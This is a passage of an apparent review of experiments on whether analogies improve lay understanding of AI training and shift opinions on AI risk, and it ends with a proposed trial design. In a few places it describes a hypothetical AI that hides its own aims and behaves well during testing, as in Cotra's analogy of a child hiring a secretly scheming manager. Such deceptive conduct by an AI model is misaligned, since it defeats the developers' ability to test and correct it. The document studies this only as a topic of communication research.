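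Enjoying an analogy has some value, since an interested listener may go on to read more. But a listener who wrongly believes she can explain how AI is trained may stop asking questions.

### Analogies and decisions

Most people who use AI never need to know how it was trained, but they may have to decide whether to trust a particular answer, as a patient or a loan applicant might. *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether analogies help with that decision. In the experiment, 280 crowd workers, paid to do small online tasks, tried to detect skin cancer with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. The experiment had five versions, with different explanations of the advice.

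Using such advice well means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right about eight pictures out of ten. A user who always follows it gets eight right but relies on it too much for the other two, while one who ignores it and guesses may get only five right because she relies on it too little. To do better than the AI, a user has to be able to tell its good advice from its bad advice.

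The study's explanations named the features behind the AI's answer. Laypeople often can't interpret these features, so the researchers added everyday comparisons. Their prostate cancer example describes a certain pattern of glands as "definitely a sign" of cancer, then compares this to recognising a unicorn by its horn.

The analogies didn't improve people's understanding of the AI system or significantly improve their decisions about when to follow it. They sometimes seemed to make those decisions worse, particularly when people could choose whether to see the analogies. They also didn't significantly slow people down or increase their mental effort.

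People relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately when they saw only the statement that the feature was a sign of the disease, without the everyday comparison. This version was the most effective at getting them to accept good advice, but it also led them to accept more bad advice. Telling laypeople what an unfamiliar term implies may therefore be more useful than adding an analogy.

The unicorn comparison also leaves out the chance of error. A horn settles whether an animal is a unicorn, but a medical sign can mislead, and this AI made mistakes. A listener who assumes the AI's advice is equally certain has no reason to question it. "It's like guessing that someone is a tourist because he is holding a map" would leave room for doubt. The study did not test such a change, so it may not help either.

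Despite these results, He and colleagues see potential in high-quality analogies. They cite participants' comments and an earlier study in which analogies rated higher for qualities such as familiarity were also rated higher for helpfulness. Both are evidence that people found the analogies helpful, not that the analogies improved understanding. In the earlier study, the same five experts gave both sets of ratings, so an expert who liked an analogy could have rated it highly on everything.

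The comments did suggest a reason for the disappointing results. Whether people followed the AI seemed to depend partly on how plausible they found the analogy and how well it fitted their experience, and an analogy can be plausible even when the AI's answer is wrong. The researchers recommend more work on adapting explanations to individuals, but the quiz results from Cao and colleagues suggest that this won't be enough to improve understanding.

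### From students and crowd workers to the public

First-year computer science students are an imperfect substitute for the public. Most have recently studied mathematics and are used to reading definitions, so they may need an analogy less than laypeople do. They are also more likely to work out where the analogy fails.

Cristescu tried to address this by including eight people without a computer science background, four in each group. The thesis found no sign that analogies worked differently for them, but four people per group is far too few to tell. The degrees of freedom in the published analysis also imply that it covered only 14 of the 23 participants.

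The adults studied by Cao and colleagues and the crowd workers studied by He and colleagues are closer to a lay audience, but they signed up for a paid task and read text on a screen. Someone listening to a talk can interrupt, look puzzled or ask what the hill stands for. Koppelaar suggests that the lack of interaction may be one reason the analogies made no measurable difference.

The theses also mostly tested a different choice from the one a public speaker faces. Koppelaar and Cristescu added an analogy to a textbook definition, so their participants always had the literal explanation as well. A speaker with two minutes often has to choose between an analogy and a definition. The analogy could then be much more useful than the theses suggest, because the audience might not understand the formal definition. It could also do more harm, because listeners would have no literal explanation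 to check it against.

None of these researchers counted the false conclusions people drew. A student who learned from the hill analogy that training lowers the loss, but also concluded that the AI wants to reach the bottom, would have got full marks. So we can't tell from these experiments whether telling people where an analogy fails prevents such mistakes.

A better trial could randomly assign a few hundred adults to hear a plain description of training, the hill analogy, or the hill analogy with its two warnings. The researchers could ask what happens if the steps are too long, and whether two AIs with the same training score will behave the same way. They could also ask how sure each person is of their answers, then repeat the questions a week later.

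## Whether analogies change what laypeople think about AI risk

An analogy may make listeners more worried about AI, or more willing to support a law on it, without teaching them anything about how AI works. As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial that tests this by presenting the same claim about AI risk with and without an analogy. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies of related things, such as human-like wording, whole arguments, stories and headlines.

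### The same text with and without human-like wording

The closest experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether wording changes readers' opinions. Writers often describe AI with verbs that suit people, such as "think" and "decide", and critics say this misleads the public. The researchers edited articles about large language models and about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products, into two versions each. For example, in one version nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

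The researchers collected 900 responses from people in the US and kept the 815 from people who passed a reading test. Each person read seven or eight pages. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

The analysis used Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. On 12 of the 13 outcomes, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording makes no difference, and the other outcome was inconclusive. For the articles about language models alone, the evidence was less clear. Seven outcomes favoured no difference, five were inconclusive, and one, about whether AI will match human teachers, weakly favoured an effect.

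Another 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less positively (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). The second result is less secure because the questions about testing were different before and after reading, and their order never varied. Hou and colleagues also compared this group only with its own earlier answers. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views on the possibility that humans might lose control of AI, which is central to most arguments about catastrophe.

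So alarming content changed some opinions within an hour, while human-like wording changed little or nothing. But we can't conclude that analogies have no effect. A phrase such as "the model thinks" compares AI to a person only in passing, and most readers have seen it many times, whereas the anthill story describes a whole situation. The articles about catastrophe explicitly compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons, but nobody read a version without the comparison, so we can't tell whether it affected opinions.

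The experiment could also have missed small effects. About 360 people read each kind of wording, which gave it a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), but not one much smaller. Wording may matter more for other outcomes. In a separate experiment with 862 people, machine-like wording in an article increased trust in AI.

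### Metaphors for biased AI

One organisation, the FrameWorks Institute, has tested metaphors about AI in randomised surveys, though the metaphors concerned bias rather than loss of control. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three surveys of 7,867 US adults in total, run between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants read a short message about AI, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about their understanding of AI and their support for policies to prevent it from causing harm.

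In the first survey, one message plainly defined AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data." Another said that AI can "amplify" society's biases, then gave almost the same definition. The second message therefore adds both a metaphor and a claim about bias, and either could change a reader's answers. To isolate the metaphor, another group would have to read the claim in literal words, such as "AI can make unfair decisions more common." The researchers also tested each message against no message at all, so a significant result could come from the information in the message.

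FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, recommends saying both that AI "echoes" society's injustices and that it "turns up the volume" on bias. These metaphors lead to opposite conclusions about whether the bias grows, because turning up the volume makes a sound louder, while an echo is fainter than the original and soon dies away.

An earlier round of 50 interviews tested seven comparisons, including one between AI and a rigged game. Because someone has to rig a game, listeners may conclude that prejudiced programmers are the problem, an idea the toolkit now warns against overemphasising. Listing the false conclusions first, as in the steps for building an analogy, would have revealed this problem before any interviews took place.

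### The metaphors people already use

Laypeople have their own comparisons for AI before a speaker offers one. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They recruited 12,933 people between May 2023 and August 2024, with four months missing, and kept 11,790 metaphors.

Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 dominant metaphors. The most common were "tool" and "brain" (10 percent each), followed by "search engine" (9 percent), and "assistant" and "robot" (8 percent each). Only 57 people, or 0.5 percent, called AI a thief. Over the period, people compared AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant and less often to a computer or search engine.

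The participants then reported how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and people who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. Cheng and colleagues write in the abstract that the metaphors and the perceptions behind them "strongly predict" trust, and give a figure of 0.21, meaning that their model accounts for 21 percent of the variation in trust. But demographics and how much people use AI account for 12 of those 21 points. The 20 metaphors add 3 points, and scores for how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor makes AI sound add another 6. For willingness to use AI, the metaphors add 2 points, so these associations are real but small.

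Even a strong association between the metaphors people use for AI and their trust in it wouldn't show that *giving* someone a metaphor changes her trust. Her trust may have come first. For example, an illustrator who thinks a company took her drawings without permission might call AI a "thief" because she already distrusts it. Something else, such as good or bad experiences with AI, may also affect both the metaphor and the trust, even if the metaphor has no effect on trust.

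| | Call AI an assistant | Trust it | Call AI something else | Trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with good experiences | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| 100 people with bad experiences | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Everyone | 80 | 56 (70%) | 120 | 64 (53%) |

Cheng and colleagues found that people who call AI an assistant are 17 percentage points more likely to trust it. They controlled for how much people use AI, but not for whether their experiences with it had been good, so persuading everyone to say "assistant" might not change anyone's trust.

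Another problem is that everyone wrote down a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so having just typed "thief" may have led someone to answer more harshly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say their data can't show cause and effect. They still advise designers to choose metaphors that encourage the right amount of trust. That advice assumes that metaphors affect trust, which they didn't test.

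In experiments on metaphors and crime policy, people who read about crime as a virus infecting a city were more likely to favour rehabilitation than people who read about it as a beast preying on the city. These results make it more plausible that analogies change what people think about AI risk, but they can't be used to estimate the size of that effect.

### Short arguments for AI risk

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested whole arguments about AI risk on the American public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI is to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was, and then gave a new estimate.

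At first, each argument came with counterarguments listed under it, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent gave the same answer. The average estimate rose from 24 percent by about 1.3 percent, which apparently means percentage points.

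That is a very small shift. If 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7 percent of the time. Grace and Young call the polls "small and scrappy" and didn't check them carefully for errors.

Ten of the eleven texts were arguments for AI risk, and one of those depends on an analogy. This is the "second species" argument discussed earlier, which AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* bases on human dominance over other animals in general, not just apes. It ranked in the middle group, as did a more literal argument about highly capable AI agents with harmful goals. Arguments about people misusing AI, AI speeding up dangerous technologies and the pace of change raised estimates more.

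This doesn't show that the analogy was useless, because the two arguments differ in more than the comparison with animals. The groups were also small. If the poll divided people evenly, about 45 read each text, and only about nine would have raised their estimates.

The control text was an argument only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates, as a control should be, but people rated it the third most compelling. A reader of the post on LessWrong pointed out that it is a compelling argument, though not about extinction. So the ratings may show only that people found a text sensible. Changes in the estimates can mislead too. The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates, but it included experts' estimates of about 5 percent. Someone who started at 20 percent and believed the argument would have had good reason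 to lower her estimate.

Noah Wilson tested longer texts and found seemingly much larger effects. In his pilot, 100 people in the US each read one of four texts about catastrophic risk, and 79 percent said afterwards that they were more concerned. About as many said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

One of his texts adapts an analogy from Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are honest, some only want the child's approval and some are secretly pursuing their own plans, but the child can't tell them apart. The child stands for the people training a superintelligent AI, and the hiring process stands for training. Fifty-two percent of those who read the text said they were moderately or much more concerned.

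The pilot can't show that the analogy caused this. Wilson didn't ask people how concerned they were before reading, only how the text had affected them afterwards. Many people will say it did out of politeness, especially since 20 of the 100 were his friends and relatives. There was also no control group, because everybody read something alarming. In the AI Impacts poll, where people gave their estimates twice, only a fifth raised theirs. That poll used shorter texts and asked a different question, but the contrast is a reason to distrust self-reported change.

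The differences between Wilson's four texts were not statistically significant either. He reports an effect size of 0.228 for concern and interprets it as a moderate impact of the material. But that figure compares the four texts with each other, so it measures how much their results differed, not how much any of them changed people's minds. The other three texts also contain comparisons, including King Midas, a genie and two species sharing a civilisation, so they can't serve as literal versions.

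### Stories, headlines and themes

Vivid stories can raise concern without any analogy. In one experiment, 1,794 people from the US, the UK and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as facial recognition bias or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other described the scale of the problem with statistics. Every story raised concern, but those about a victim raised it significantly more. People also found those stories more vivid, and this statistically accounted for the difference in concern.

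The study had no group that read nothing, but it didn't need one to compare stories about victims with statistics, because both groups read about the same risks. The researchers suggested that compelling analogies might work better than abstract descriptions, but they hadn't tested any, and an analogy isn't necessarily vivid in the same way as a story about a victim. A story about a named person harmed by a chatbot is an example of the risk, whereas the analogy of the eight-year-old heir describes someone who isn't at risk from AI.

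In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) report three experiments that tested news headlines on a total of 10,800 people. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some described its present harms, and others described its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about present harms, which worried people more throughout. The experiments are large enough to make this result persuasive. But the headlines differed in what they claimed, so we can't tell from them whether an image or comparison in a headline matters.

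Raising concern about a risk is also different from getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the theme that mobilised them least, while jobs and children mobilised them most. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating AI among 2,142 Americans.

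### A trial that would isolate the analogy

The studies that bear most directly on analogies each lack something.

| Study | What it measured | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Opinions, including concern about losing control | Yes, the same articles in less human-like words |
| FrameWorks Institute | Understanding of AI and policy support | Yes, people who read no message |
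| Cheng and colleagues | Trust and willingness to use AI | No, and nobody supplied a metaphor |
| AI Impacts | Estimated risk | Yes, people who read about music |
| Wilson | Self-reported change in concern and policy support | No, only other alarming texts |
| Victim stories | Concern before and after | Yes, the same risks with statistics |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Concern | Yes, people who read other headlines |

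Only the FrameWorks surveys tested what people understood. A trial like the one suggested earlier for the hill analogy could also test this. Here is how its three versions might look with a claim about risk and a shortened form of Wilson's story.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Literal | "An AI that passes its tests may still be unsafe. Developers can test it only in some situations, and it may behave differently in others." |
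| With an analogy | The same text, and then: "It's like an eight-year-old hiring someone to run her company. A crook can behave perfectly at the interview." |
| With an analogy and its breakdown points | All of that, and then: "But the crook had his plans before he arrived, while an AI gets any aims it has from training. And an AI that goes wrong later may not have been hiding anything." |

The last two sentences of the third version contain facts about AI that the first two versions leave out, so its readers might do better on a quiz just because they were told more. A fourth group should therefore read the literal text with those facts added but without the crook. A fifth group should read something irrelevant of about the same length, as in the AI Impacts poll, to show how much answers change without any relevant information.

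The questions then have to include some that a person reasoning from the crook would get wrong.

| Question | Right answer | Answer the crook suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An AI passed every test, then gave dangerous advice in a situation nobody had tested. Must it have been deceiving its testers? | No | Yes |
| Could inspectors find an AI's secret plan before training starts? | No, because it starts out as mostly random numbers | Yes |
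| Can developers make an AI safer by training it differently, or only by screening it more strictly? | Different training can help too | Only by screening |
| Two AIs did equally well on every test. Could one of them still cause harm later? | Yes | Yes |

The last question checks whether people understood the claim itself. It also catches anyone who has become suspicious and rejects whatever the story suggests.

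The same people should say how likely they think serious harm from AI is, how worried they are and which policies they want. The policy questions should include tradeoffs, such as whether a useful medical AI should wait six months for more tests. Asking only whether AI needs regulation would leave an analogy little room to raise support, because *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found strong support in all seven countries surveyed.

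If 20 percent of the literal group give a wrong answer and the analogy raises that share to 30 percent, the trial needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a shift in worry of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 400 people per group, or 2,000 in all. That is more people than Hou and colleagues recruited but far fewer than took part in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

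If the analogy makes people both more worried and more likely to believe that a faulty AI must have been lying, at least some of the worry may come from a false picture, as Barnett fears. If the warnings remove the mistake and the worry stays, the speaker loses nothing by including them. But the warnings might also reduce the worry for a bad reason. In the AI Impacts polls, adding counterarguments turned a small rise into a fall, and a reader may take "the comparison goes wrong here" as a sign that the claim itself is doubtful. The literal text with the same facts would help tell these cases apart, because it corrects the picture without criticising anything the speaker has just said.

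One story about a crook can't represent all analogies, so the trial should repeat the design with other claims and comparisons. It could also settle part of the argument over the chimpanzee and the golden retriever. Two groups would read the same literal sentence, saying that people can raise an animal without knowing for certain how it will behave as an adult. Only the animal used as the example would differ. If the chimpanzee group then gave a higher estimate of the danger from AI, the choice of animal would explain the difference.
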